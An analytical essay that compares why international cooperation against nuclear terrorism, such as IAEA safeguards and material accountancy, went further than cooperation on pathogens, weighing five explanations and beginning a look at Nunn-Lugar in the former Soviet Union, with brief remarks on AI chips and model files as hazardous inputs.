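# Why nuclear security cooperation outran biological weapons cooperation, and what the comparison implies for AI

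## Fissile material, pathogens and the fear of terrorists

Governments cooperate much more closely to keep nuclear material from terrorists than to keep pathogens from them. International inspectors check civilian nuclear stocks across most of the world, and a treaty obliges its members to guard nuclear material against theft. Pathogens have no international inspectorate, and each country decides largely for itself how well its laboratories secure them. Yet since about 2001, senators, expert commissions and a UN secretary-general have described biological terrorism as a danger comparable to nuclear terrorism, and some have thought it more likely.

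The simplest explanation for the gap between nuclear and biological cooperation is physical, since inspectors can weigh plutonium, while bacteria multiply, occur in the wild and are kept in thousands of laboratories. But politics, industry, the age of the institutions or unequal fear of the two threats could have produced the same gap. The cause matters because governments now face a similar choice with AI. Every large AI system depends on specialised chips, which must be manufactured and shipped, and on a file of numbers learned in training, which anyone who holds it can copy. Chips, model files, plutonium and pathogens are all hazardous inputs, meaning that the harm in question cannot happen without them. Input control means trying to prevent that harm by counting, guarding or restricting these inputs.

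### Fissile material and how inspectors count it

In a nuclear explosive, neutrons split atomic nuclei, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split further nuclei in a chain reaction. Fissile isotopes are those that neutrons of any energy can split. In discussions of terrorism, "fissile material" usually means highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, and making either requires industrial facilities. Natural uranium is only about 0.7% uranium-235, a fissile isotope. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that inspects civilian nuclear sites, classes uranium as highly enriched when it is at least 20% uranium-235. Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces. Reactors produce it inside uranium fuel, and a reprocessing plant must then separate it.

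A bomb needs kilograms of this material because in a small lump most neutrons escape through the surface before they hit another nucleus, and the reaction dies out. The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", which is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 contained in highly enriched uranium. It defines this as the approximate amount at which one cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. The figure allows for losses in processing, and the IAEA warns against confusing it with a critical mass, the least material that will sustain a chain reaction. It is also often mistaken for the minimum needed for a bomb, as the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month, and in a 2025 report on Iran the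 IAEA noted that its check of the country's declared stock was overdue by that measure.

The method behind these checks is material accountancy, which is bookkeeping backed by measurement. For any site and any period:

**missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock**

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg. The books then show 110 kg. If the staff measure only 109 kg on site, 1 kg is missing.

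Whether the missing kilogram is alarming depends on the plant. Where the material comes in identifiable items, such as fuel assemblies, the discrepancy should be exactly zero, and anything else calls for an investigation. Where it comes as powder or liquid, some error is normal, because instruments are imprecise and material clings to pipes and filters. For plants that reprocess plutonium, the IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of about 1%, so the missing kilogram in the example could easily be measurement error. At a plant handling 800 kg, 1% is 8 kg, a whole significant quantity. Nuclear accountancy is therefore less exact than its reputation, and inspectors supplement it with seals and surveillance.

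Still, the sum has a sound basis, because plutonium in a store does not increase. In a reactor, some uranium burns up and some plutonium forms, but physicists can calculate both changes, and the IAEA has standard entries for them in the accounts.

The formula is unreliable for living cultures because they multiply. A laboratory might begin the year with ten vials of a bacterium, receive none, ship none and end with ten. The formula gives zero, but someone may have removed a trace from one vial, too little for any count to show, which can multiply elsewhere. Ordinary research also changes the stock without any delivery or shipment, because researchers grow new material and destroy old material, so a balance other than zero is poor evidence of theft.

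Jonathan Tucker, a specialist in biological arms control, drew this conclusion in 2003 in the Arms Control Association's *Preventing the Misuse of Pathogens*. He still wanted laboratories to keep inventories and record who handled each sample, but he thought such a system must ultimately rely on the honesty of the staff, and therefore on background checks. He used the term biosecurity for measures against the theft, diversion or malicious use of pathogens. People often confuse it with biosafety, which is about preventing accidents.

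### Tucker's comparison

Tucker also set the two kinds of material side by side. His table, slightly condensed, runs as follows.

| | Fissile material | Pathogens |
|---|---|---|
| In nature | Absent | Generally present |
| Character | Non-living, synthetic | Living, able to replicate |
| Production | Difficult and costly | Easy and cheap |
| Variety | Plutonium and highly enriched uranium only | More than 20 suited to warfare |
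| Inventory | Possible to track by quantity | Unreliable |
| Detection from a distance | Possible, through radiation | Impossible with the technology of 2003 |
| Location | A limited number of military sites | Many types of facility, and several places within each |
| Civilian use | Little | Wide use in medicine and industry |

Because pathogens occur in nature, securing laboratories cannot cut off the supply completely, except for smallpox, which officially survives in two repositories. Tucker still saw value in guarding laboratories and collections. Wild strains vary greatly in how dangerous they are, and he expected terrorists to have a better chance with a well-characterised strain from a laboratory or a collection. On his account, guarding the collections pushes an attacker towards a less reliable source, which is a real benefit, though a smaller one than guarding nuclear material provides.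 Pathogens' ability to replicate undermines input control more than their natural occurrence does, because the size of a theft no longer limits the size of the harm, as the ten vials illustrate.

In *Biotechnology and the Challenge to Arms Control* (2006), Chyba argued that producing nuclear weapons involves much tighter bottlenecks than biological work does. Anyone who wants a nuclear weapon and cannot steal the material has to enrich uranium, or produce plutonium and reprocess it, and each of these is a large industrial undertaking that inspectors can look for. Chyba expected the biological bottlenecks to loosen further as laboratory techniques became automated. Growing an organism is easy and cheap, but at least one rich and determined group has failed to turn one into a weapon.

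The short list of nuclear materials makes them easier to regulate. A rule can name plutonium and highly enriched uranium in one line and stay valid for decades. (The IAEA adds uranium-233, a rarer isotope.) A list of pathogens requires continuing negotiation over what belongs on it. Radiation also helps, because monitors at gates and borders can detect it.

Pathogen inventories are unreliable partly because of biology and partly because of neglect. In 2002 the inspector-general of the US Department of Agriculture reported that many of the department's 124 laboratories could not account accurately for their stocks of animal and plant pathogens. Biology does not prevent a laboratory from knowing which strains it has and in which freezer. Tucker wrote that researchers had long mailed cultures to one another informally, and that controls had grown out of concern for safety far more than for security.

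The contrast in location between fissile material and pathogens is also less sharp than it looks. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. Tucker put the number of culture collections, the institutions that store and sell microbes, at roughly 1,500, and an inspectorate can evidently handle about that many sites. But the collections are only the most visible holders of microbes. Thousands of research and clinical laboratories hold them too, whereas only a fraction of nuclear sites hold material that could go directly into a weapon. Tucker thought that about a third of the collections outside the United States might hold dangerous pathogens without adequate security. More than two-thirds of collections worldwide did not belong to the federation that advises them on security.

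The two fields differ more sharply in how much civilian work depends on the dangerous material. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to well below 20%, so governments can severely restrict highly enriched uranium without disrupting the electricity industry. Biology has no equivalent threshold, and a vaccine developer may need the same strain that worries security officials.

Location and civilian use also differ from the other entries because policy helped to shape them. Governments made the first fissile material themselves, for weapons, and kept it behind fences from the start. Microbiology did not develop this way. Some of the eight contrasts may therefore be results of the cooperation that needs explaining, so it would be premature to treat them all as facts of nature and conclude that physics explains the gap.

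### Three kinds of cooperation

"Nuclear cooperation" and "biological cooperation" each cover at least three activities, and comparisons often slide from one to another.

One activity is verification, which means checking that states keep a treaty. The inspectors are checking on a government that may be hiding something from them. For nuclear material, the IAEA does this through safeguards, which are inspections to check that states do not divert civilian material to weapons. Another activity is protecting material from thieves, called nuclear security for nuclear material and biosecurity for pathogens. Here the government is normally on the inspectors' side, because it also wants to prevent theft, and international law leaves the guarding to each state. The third is outlawing acts by non-state actors, people or groups who act without a government's authority, so that police and courts everywhere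 can deal with them.

Checks on states rest mainly on two treaties. The first, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five states as nuclear-armed, bars its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons and requires them to accept safeguards. In exchange, the treaty affirms their right to civilian nuclear energy and commits all members to pursue disarmament.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans all members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, with no exception for great powers. It does not provide for routine inspections.

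| | Nuclear | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that states keep a treaty | Non-Proliferation Treaty, with IAEA safeguards | Biological Weapons Convention, with annual declarations but no inspectorate |
| Protecting material from thieves | Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, amended in 2005 | National rules of very uneven quality, with no dedicated treaty |
| Outlawing acts by non-state actors | Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) and a convention against nuclear terrorism (2005) | Resolution 1540, and the convention's duty on members to ban such weapons at home |

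The UN secretary-general can investigate alleged use of biological weapons. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, called this power vital because the Biological Weapons Convention has no investigative machinery of its own. Security Council Resolution 1540 also addresses theft by requiring states to control and secure nuclear, chemical and biological materials, but it sets no common standard for doing so. A UN official noted in UN Geneva's *Green Cross International Forum* (2006) that it was the first Security Council resolution on the spread of weapons of mass destruction to focus particularly on non-state actors.

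Nuclear and biological weapons cooperation differ most on inspections of states and least on criminal law against terrorists. This matters for any argument that draws conclusions about bioterrorism from IAEA inspections. Safeguards exist because governments distrust one another, whereas rules against terrorists rest on a wish, shared even by rival governments, that no terrorist group should get a weapon. Governments can share that wish more easily than they can trust one another, and one would expect it to produce cooperation in both fields if they felt it equally in both.

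### How similar the fears were

Some terrorist groups sought both nuclear and biological weapons. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo underground in 1995, had tried and failed to attack the city with anthrax two years earlier. Its members also looked for uranium in Australia and asked about buying a warhead in Russia. Al-Qaeda tried to buy uranium in Sudan in the 1990s, according to a defector's testimony in a New York court in 2001. It also pursued a biological programme in Afghanistan, which Chyba judged from the public evidence to be more an aspiration than a capability. Neither group came close to succeeding with either weapon. Their record gives reason to fear terrorists' intentions in both fields, but little reason to fear one kind of weapon much more than the other.

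An actual attack set biology apart. In the autumn of 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American media offices and senators; 22 people fell ill and five died. The Associated Press reported in *US team tours Africa to boost bioterror safety* (2010) that the FBI had concluded an Army scientist was responsible. The FBI traced the spores to the Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, although a National Research Council panel found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not settle their origin. Investigators had earlier found that the laboratory repeatedly failed to account for its samples in the 1980s and 1990s. If the FBI was right, the deadliest biological attack in modern American history came from a trusted insider at a government institute, and counting vials is least effective at detecting theft by such insiders.

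The letters changed American policy quickly. Congress gave the National Institutes of Health more than $1.5 billion for 2003 to work on countermeasures to bioterrorism, five times the previous year's sum. The increase is good evidence of fear, but the money bought vaccines, drugs and laboratories at home, which required no agreement with other countries. Tucker worried that the spending would multiply the number of people with access to dangerous pathogens.

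*The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) is the closest thing to a measurement of the two fears. Richard Lugar, a US senator who had spent a decade funding the removal of Soviet weapons, sent questionnaires to 132 security experts in late 2004 and early 2005, and 85 replied. Their median estimate of the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years was 20%, and the average was 29.2%. For a major biological terrorist attack, the median was also 20% and the average was 32.6%.

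Several things weaken the survey as evidence that experts feared nuclear and biological attacks equally. Lugar said that it was not a scientific poll, and *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024) found that most later documents citing it had ignored his warning. He and his staff picked respondents they knew, whose answers to both ten-year questions ranged from 0 to 100%. None of the attacks he asked about has happened since. Unlike the biological question, the nuclear one included attacks by governments, although 79% of respondents thought terrorists were the more likely culprits. Lugar also didn't ask how bad respondents expected each attack to be, so they may have feared one more than the other even if they thought both equally likely.

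The respondents' priorities leaned towards nuclear threats. For a plurality, the top priority was securing and dismantling weapons and materials in the former Soviet Union, which included biological and chemical stocks as well as nuclear ones. The next most common top priority was the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea. But when Lugar asked what most needed more attention, the most common answer, from about one respondent in ten, was terrorist use of chemical and biological weapons.

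Kofi Annan, then UN secretary-general, took much the same view. In April 2006 he called biological terrorism "the most important under-addressed threat relating to terrorism", in a report that UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, later reprinted. That November he told the members of the Biological Weapons Convention that "the horror of biological weapons is shared by all", according to UN News' *Annan calls for strategy to prevent biological weapons falling into terrorists' hands*. He feared nuclear terrorism too, but did not want the same institutions for both threats. In 2005 he urged states to deny terrorists nuclear material by securing it, consolidating it and where possible eliminating it, then said that the best defence against biological terrorism was stronger public health. By 2006 he expected the fight against the misuse of biotechnology to resemble the fight against cybercrime more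 than the control of nuclear proliferation.

In December 2008 a commission created by the US Congress and led by the former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent published *World at Risk*. The commission judged that terrorists were more likely to obtain and use a biological weapon than a nuclear one, and that an attack with some weapon of mass destruction was more likely than not by the end of 2013. The forecast did badly, since no mass-casualty terrorist attack with a nuclear or biological weapon followed, but the report still shows what senior Americans feared in 2008.

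All of this evidence dates from after 2001, and most of it is American. Koblentz (2004), in *Pathogens as Weapons*, attributed the new prominence of biological weapons to revelations in the 1990s about the Soviet and Iraqi programmes, the attacks of 2001, and advances in the life sciences throughout the period. Tucker said laboratories were lax partly because people had not recognised that biological threats were as dangerous as nuclear ones, particularly before September 2001. The IAEA dates from 1957, and governments feared biological terrorism far less when they built the core of the nuclear system.

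Even afterwards, governments were slow to put money into preventing biological terrorism. In 2002 the G8 group of large economies launched a Global Partnership, planned at $20 billion over ten years, to keep nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists. Its mandate included biology from the start, but members did not agree to put more emphasis on it until 2010, according to *Make science evolve into a One Health approach*, a white paper on health security.

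Outside the rich countries the ranking was different again. In October 2005 a meeting of scientists, lawyers and officials in Uganda issued the Kampala Compact. Chyba quotes its statements that biological weapons could be "catastrophic for Africa" and that it was "illegitimate" to address them without also addressing infectious disease and public health. He compares the roughly 14 million people killed by infectious disease each year, most of them in developing countries, with the five killed by the anthrax letters.

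The delegates took terrorism seriously. East Africa had suffered several attacks, and the Mail & Guardian's *Why Africa must address bioterror concerns* (2005) describes a meeting that called for strict measures against the misuse of biology. But Uganda already had natural anthrax. An outbreak in a national park had killed more than 200 hippopotamuses and reportedly at least a dozen people who lived nearby, more than twice the number killed by the anthrax letters in the United States. Local veterinarians first mistook it for another disease, and the samples had to go to Berlin for confirmation. A better laboratory would help with natural outbreaks like this one as well as with attacks, while a better lock on the freezer would help only against terrorists. Five years later Kevin Wickel, writing for the Stimson Center in Washington, found that biosafety and biosecurity in East Africa had been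 largely overlooked for lack of resources.

One meeting, organised jointly with an American consortium, cannot represent the views of the developing world, and some people have argued the opposite. *Comparison and Analysis of Biological Agent Category Lists* (2014) argues that densely populated countries with small biodefence budgets would suffer more from bioterrorism than rich ones, and so have more reason to prepare. They probably would suffer more, but that does not mean they should spend the next dollar of their health budgets on preparing for it.

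African governments have since moved somewhat towards the security agenda while keeping their own order of priorities. In November 2025 delegates from 49 African countries met in Nairobi to discuss the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Kenyan official who opened the workshop argued mainly from the example of COVID-19, as Citizen Digital reported in *Kenya rallies African nations to tighten biosecurity laws*. An African statement on the convention that the United Nations published the same year lists terrorist and criminal groups as a threat and mentions "pressing development priorities" in the same sentence. In May 2026 at least three weeks passed between the first deaths from a strain of Ebola in the Democratic Republic of Congo and laboratory confirmation of the strain. By then, allAfrica reported, 80 people had died and the virus had reached Kampala.

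## Explanations for the gap and what each predicts

Analysts have given five main explanations for the gap between nuclear and biological cooperation: the nature of the materials, the secrets a foreign inspector might learn, the interests of powerful states and industries, the IAEA's head start, and unequal fear of the two kinds of weapons. These explanations overlap, and several of the scholars below accept more than one. But they lead to different predictions about unusual cases, such as the smallpox virus, which officially exists in only two places.

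### Bottlenecks and input control

*Toward Biological Security* (Chyba, 2002) ranks weapons by how hard it is to stop them spreading, from nuclear weapons, the easiest to stop, through chemical, radiological and biological weapons to cyber-weapons, the hardest. Chyba disliked the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" because it hides these differences.

Enrichment and plutonium production are bottlenecks in making nuclear weapons. Inspectors can monitor the plants that a government declares, and foreign intelligence may find the ones it hides. Iraq still made significant progress on enrichment while it was a treaty member under inspection. But in 1992 IAEA inspectors in North Korea found discrepancies indicating that the country had used its plutonium plant more often than it had admitted. Theft avoids these bottlenecks, so, as Chyba noted, preventing nuclear theft became a high priority after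 the Cold War.

Making biological weapons involves no stage as conspicuous as this. Drug companies and even breweries use fermenters that could also grow the agent for a weapon. American and British government institutes had sent the anthrax strain used in the 2001 letters to about a dozen laboratories for routine research.

Chyba and Greninger (2004) noted in *Biotechnology and Bioterrorism* that President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there would be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. There were six in 1975, and eight or nine in 2004. They credited the non-proliferation system with limiting the spread, but thought it depended on a technical barrier, since even gas centrifuges, the enrichment technology that most favours proliferators, were beyond non-state groups. In biology they expected the barriers to keep falling, because demand for better medicines and crops was driving the technology forward.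 They thought the world would have to "cope with, rather than shape" its biological future.

They saw the obvious objection that people once thought the spread of nuclear weapons was inevitable too, and that governments stopped it partly by refusing to believe this. They answered this objection by saying that biotechnology is far more widely available. That is true but doesn't fully answer it, because nuclear technology is scarce partly because governments have worked to keep it so.

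Chyba and Greninger still saw some value in input control for pathogens. They wanted better security for the most dangerous collections and warned against rejecting a measure because it does not solve the whole problem. In 2006 Chyba added that inspections likely to miss a small genetic engineering laboratory could still be useful against large-scale production.

Elisa Harris, who edited a comparison of three technologies for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in 2016, used a similar line. Harris, in *Concluding Observations*, put nuclear technology at the governable end, information technology at the other and biology in between. Some of her figures show the differences in scale:

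| | Nuclear | Biological | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Military | Civilian | Civilian |
| What governments would have to control | A few materials and two key technologies, enrichment and reprocessing | More than 125 pathogens and toxins, and nine categories of equipment | No special materials; some 15 billion connected devices |
| Who has it | 15 countries with enrichment or reprocessing plants | Public and private laboratories in many countries | Almost everyone |

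Nuclear technology has several chokepoints, meaning stages of production that few actors control and every user depends on, while information technology has none. Harris based her case partly on this difference, but also on the facts that governments had run nuclear technology from the beginning and that everyone knew the damage it could do.

Biology has 13 of the 15 kinds of international measure in her inventory of existing rules, which range from treaties to codes of conduct. It lacks only international oversight of the kind the IAEA provides and a database for tracking smuggled material. At the national level, she found examples of five kinds of biological rule with no nuclear equivalent, such as security reviews of research papers. The inventory records only whether an example of each measure exists somewhere, so a voluntary manual counts as much as a binding treaty. Even so, it suggests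 that the gap between the two fields lies mostly in whether outsiders can check compliance.

The bottleneck argument predicts that governments will control a pathogen almost as tightly as plutonium if they can count the stocks of it. It also predicts that they will struggle to control radioactive material once it has thousands of holders, however much they fear it.

### What inspectors would see

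Inspectors can count plutonium only if a government lets them in, but letting them in could also show a rival the country's weaknesses elsewhere. Any arms control agreement has to reveal enough to expose cheating without revealing those weaknesses. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that two features of a technology determine how hard it is to do both.

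Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian use. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that no cargo ship carries, so a photograph may be enough to tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe judge distinguishability by four things: what the technology looks like, whether military and civilian versions follow the same development path, whether their users deploy them in the same way, and how quickly someone could convert one into the other. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are harder to tell apart.

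Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. The more integrated a technology is, the more an inspector might learn by accident. Someone checking a drone factory for armed models could also see power systems used in valuable commercial drones, whereas a visitor to a nuclear power station learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft. Cost also affects integration, because cheap technologies spread into more uses.

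Combining the two features gives four zones.

| | Easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Few obstacles to agreement (long-range missiles since 1970) | States need intrusive inspections and can tolerate them (nuclear technology) |
| **Many uses** | States need less inspection and restrict what there is (warships, aircraft) | "Dead zone": states need intrusive inspections but cannot tolerate them (cyber-weapons, biology since 1953) |

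Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, excluding components such as microprocessors. Some technologies changed character over time, so the test covered 29 episodes. By their own scoring, 23 episodes strongly support the theory, five are neutral and one, biology since 1953, gives moderate support.

That tally is impressive, but it should be discounted somewhat because the same two people rated the technologies and judged the outcomes, and they reduced each feature to "high" or "low". More than half the episodes fall in the zone of warships and aircraft, and only five fall in the dead zone. The raters also gave chemical technology the same ratings as modern biology but placed it in a zone with better prospects.

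The more persuasive evidence comes from technologies that changed while the rivals stayed the same. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space flight, so the United States asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known open sites. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two governments agreed on limits. Better spy satellites had helped, but Vaynman and Volpe cite a 1971 American intelligence estimate that emphasized the visible differences between missiles and space rockets.

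By contrast, peaceful and hostile spacecraft became harder to tell apart as they grew more versatile, because a vehicle that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. In talks on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned systems. The Americans refused, and the talks stalled. In June 1979, the same two governments signed the SALT II treaty on missiles (which the US Senate never ratified). Relations between them were the same in both negotiations, so it is hard to explain by politics alone why only one produced a treaty.

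Vaynman and Volpe disagree with the bottleneck argument about nuclear technology. They rate its civilian and military uses as hard to distinguish on all four counts, because the plants that serve a civilian power programme can also produce material for a bomb. An American intelligence estimate of 1963 called the early stages of the plutonium route "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". In 1967 an American official wrote that governments could often locate a nuclear plant by their own means but usually could not find out what went on inside without inspection. Bottlenecks therefore make it easier to know where to inspect, but inspections are still necessary.

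On this account, states accepted the inspections because the inspections revealed so little. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal nuclear industrial secrets, but they raised no concern about the rest of the economy or the army. They also saw an advantage in showing Moscow that they were not building a bomb.

The two explanations agree that nuclear inspection should be easier than biological inspection but disagree about why. They are not wholly independent, though. Inspectors can check a material balance in a plutonium plant but have no comparable calculation to check in a vaccine factory. Vaynman and Volpe do not rate technologies on whether inspectors can count anything, so some of the success they attribute to nuclear technology's isolation may come from material accountancy.

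Volpe later applied the theory to biology on his own, in a 2024 collection of essays from NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats. Research on a natural outbreak uses much the same methods as research on a weapon, and most past weapons programmes were small and hidden among larger defensive projects. Meanwhile, civilian biotechnology grew into a major industry. Scientists learned to transfer genes between organisms in 1973, American regulators approved the first genetically engineered drug in 1982, and by 2000 they had approved more than 125. Inspectors looking for weapons would therefore see the industry's commercial secrets.

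The dates fit the theory poorly. Vaynman and Volpe start the dead zone in 1953, when scientists discovered the structure of DNA, but genetic engineering and the industry based on it still did not exist when governments negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention between 1968 and 1971. Volpe writes in his essay that the drafters foresaw the spread of biotechnology. He also gives a simpler reason for the missing inspections: the Soviet Union would not have accepted inspectors on its territory. High integration explains the failure to add inspections in the 1990s much better than it explains their absence in 1972.

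For technologies in the dead zone, the NTI essay recommends agreements that need no inspectors. Governments can restrict exports of a recognisable part of the technology, as the Australia Group, an informal club of exporting countries, does for certain pathogens and equipment. The share covered by such restrictions can shrink, however. By 2012 the equivalent rules for drones covered only 7% of existing models. Governments can also agree on rules for behaviour whose effects everyone can see, but they can then respond only after the harm is done. Vaynman and Volpe expected AI to end up in the dead zone too.

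Their theory is about governments checking on one another. It also implies, though they do not say so, that cooperation against terrorism should work about as well in biology as in nuclear technology when it doesn't require foreigners to look inside laboratories. The small difference between the two fields in criminal law fits this prediction.

### Great powers, companies and defence officials

A political explanation is that the great powers stood to gain from nuclear cooperation. By the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries getting nuclear weapons. Some scholars argue that they colluded to create the Non-Proliferation Treaty and pushed weaker states into it, a view that Vaynman defended a version of with Andrew Coe in 2015. Others give more credit to the weaker states, which won concessions in return for signing. In either case the great powers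 gained something valuable and gave up little, because the treaty does not oblige the five recognised nuclear states to accept safeguards.

The biological convention offered the United States and the Soviet Union no such bargain, because its ban applies to them too. If it had included inspections, inspectors would presumably have visited their laboratories on the same terms as everyone else's.

According to Harris, the American biotechnology and pharmaceutical industries opposed on-site inspections while governments were negotiating a protocol to check compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. In July 2001, after six years of talks, the Bush administration rejected the draft. Chyba records its three objections: the protocol could expose companies' confidential information, it did not sufficiently protect American biodefence programmes, and it would not make cheating easier to detect.

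Supporters of almost every explanation can cite that decision as evidence. Exposed trade secrets and defence research are the harms that Vaynman and Volpe describe, and doubts about catching cheats fit the bottleneck argument. A defender of the political account would answer that the decision still depended on how people weighed those harms. The companies and defence officials who would have suffered them had a clear reason to lobby, while the benefits would have been spread thinly over the whole world.

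Nuclear companies have interests too, and countries that export reactors have resisted tighter conditions on their sales. Harris suggests this did less damage because governments are so central to nuclear technology that they generally settle such conflicts internally, whereas private companies and universities dominate biology.

Vaynman and Volpe do not deny this, but they object that political accounts overlook how the technology made the nuclear bargain possible. They suggest that power and domestic politics may matter most where a technology poses few obstacles, and little in the dead zone. If politics matters more than they allow, cooperation should break down when relations between governments do, even though the plutonium has not changed. Inspecting a widely used material should also be possible once the major powers and the industry agree to it.

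### The head start of the IAEA

When the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, the IAEA was already thirteen years old. Governments could have compliance checked by an agency that had staff, procedures and some experience, and they have kept adding to its work. After the discovery of Iraq's enrichment programme, the agency proposed short-notice inspections of sites that a government had not declared. It also took on work against the theft of nuclear material. In 2016 Harris cited IAEA guidelines on nuclear security, a database of trafficking cases and a division that helps countries protect their material.

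For the same three tasks in biology, she lists a manual from the World Health Organization, no database, and a programme run by Interpol. The biological convention's implementing office is small, and the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, described its staff and resources as meagre.

The strongest version of this explanation is that advantages accumulate. Creating an agency is expensive and contentious, but giving an existing one another task is comparatively easy. A modest lead in 1957 could therefore grow into a large one even if the materials were no different and people feared them equally.

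Biology did have an international agency. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948, nine years before the IAEA, but governments chose not to make it an inspectorate. The lack of a biological IAEA may therefore be a result of the other causes rather than a separate cause. Showing that institutions matter independently would require an example of an agency that extended its work to a material as hard to count as pathogens, or that kept operating after the governments behind it had fallen out.

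### Unequal fear

Governments may have done more to control nuclear weapons than biological ones because they feared them more. Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed in 1945 what nuclear weapons do to a city, and no biological attack has done comparable harm. Harris concludes that governments accept limits on a useful technology only when the stakes are high enough, and that the threat to human lives has counted most. As evidence, she cites cyber-attacks, which were frequent and costly but had prompted few controls by 2016, perhaps because nobody had died. Governments that do not share the fear expect a reward for cooperating. Developing countries generally did not share Western worries about biological research, and some suspected that the proposed rules were a pretext for denying them technology.

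The timing also fits, since the core of the nuclear system was built before biological terrorism became a serious worry. Greater fear of nuclear than of biological weapons in the 1950s and 1960s could have given nuclear institutions a lead that then lasted on its own.

This explanation is weaker after 2001, when American experts and officials feared the two threats about equally but the gap remained. Even the fear that followed the anthrax letters that autumn did not produce inspections. In November, weeks after the letters, the American official John Bolton told members of the Biological Weapons Convention that the inspection protocol was "dead, and is not going to be resurrected". *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that he instead offered nine voluntary measures, beginning with making it a crime to acquire or possess biological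 weapons.

Fear of terrorists may lead to a different kind of cooperation. Rival governments all wanted to keep biological weapons from terrorists, and Bolton's proposals for criminal law served that aim without opening American laboratories to inspection. The protocol was designed to catch cheating by governments, so a government worried about terrorists had less reason to want it.

### Cases that separate the explanations

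Comparing plutonium with anthrax will not show which of the five explanations is right, because all five fit. Plutonium is scarce, inspectors can check it without learning much else, the great powers wanted it controlled, an agency was available, and people were afraid. Nearly all of these conditions are reversed for anthrax.

Cases that depart from this pattern are more useful. Smallpox is a pathogen that officially exists at only two monitored sites, as Chyba and Greninger note. Hospitals and factories in most countries use radioactive sources, which cannot fuel a nuclear explosion but could contaminate a city centre. Chemical weapons inspectors took on an industry with more than 6,000 relevant sites. Relations between Washington and Moscow have swung from partnership to hostility, while the physics of plutonium has not changed. There are too few such cases for a statistical test, and more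 than one explanation may be right, but the predictions differ enough to be worth writing down beforehand.

| Explanation | A pathogen is countable | Nuclear material is diffuse | Governments inspect a diffuse material anyway | Relations collapse, material unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Input control** | Control nearly as tight as for plutonium | Weak control, despite the nuclear label | Inspectors catch large-scale production at best | Cooperation continues, because counting is as easy as before |
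| **Inspection costs** | Inspection is acceptable if the sites are isolated from other work | Rules that need no foreign access; few intrusive inspections | Possible only if inspectors cannot see unrelated secrets | Little change from the technology itself, though each side may fear spying more |
| **Politics and interests** | Tight control only if the major powers want it | Depends on who gains and whether industry objects | Possible once the major powers and industry agree | Cooperation collapses too |
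| **Institutions** | Tight control if an existing agency takes it on | The IAEA extends its work to it, so control is better than for pathogens | Possible once an agency exists, and easier to expand afterwards | Permanent agencies carry on; temporary programmes end |
| **Unequal fear** | Control matches the feared death toll, whether or not anyone can count the material | Weaker control than for bomb material, because fewer people would die | Possible if governments fear the weapon enough | Work against terrorists continues while both sides still fear them |

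## Nuclear and biological cooperation in the former Soviet Union

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, it left behind the world's largest nuclear arsenal and largest biological weapons programme, in countries that could barely pay their guards and scientists. The United States offered to help secure both. Cooperation went much further on the nuclear side, even though the donor, the main recipient and the decade were the same, and American officials feared in both fields that someone would steal or sell dangerous material.

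Besides the material, the two programs differed in legal status and secrecy. Moscow had openly been a nuclear power since 1949, but its biological weapons had been illegal since 1975 and it had always denied having them.

### Buying security for Soviet nuclear material

A failed coup in Moscow in August 1991 made members of the US Congress worry about who controlled Soviet nuclear weapons. That November, Congress passed an amendment by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar that let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million helping the Soviet Union and its successors transport, store and destroy the weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2015), many in Congress first saw the money as an emergency response to impending chaos. The effort grew into the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, usually called Nunn-Lugar, which ran in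 Russia for more than twenty years.

About 10,000 Soviet strategic warheads were in service in 1991, including some 1,500 in Ukraine, 1,300 in Kazakhstan and 80 in Belarus. All three countries agreed to give up every warhead on their territory (NTI 2012), and the last had gone to Russia by the end of 1996. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013) counted 7,616 warheads deactivated by May 2013, from a starting stock of 13,300, and security upgrades at 24 warhead storage sites. Arms control treaties required some of these reductions, so the programme partly paid for disarmament that Moscow had already promised.

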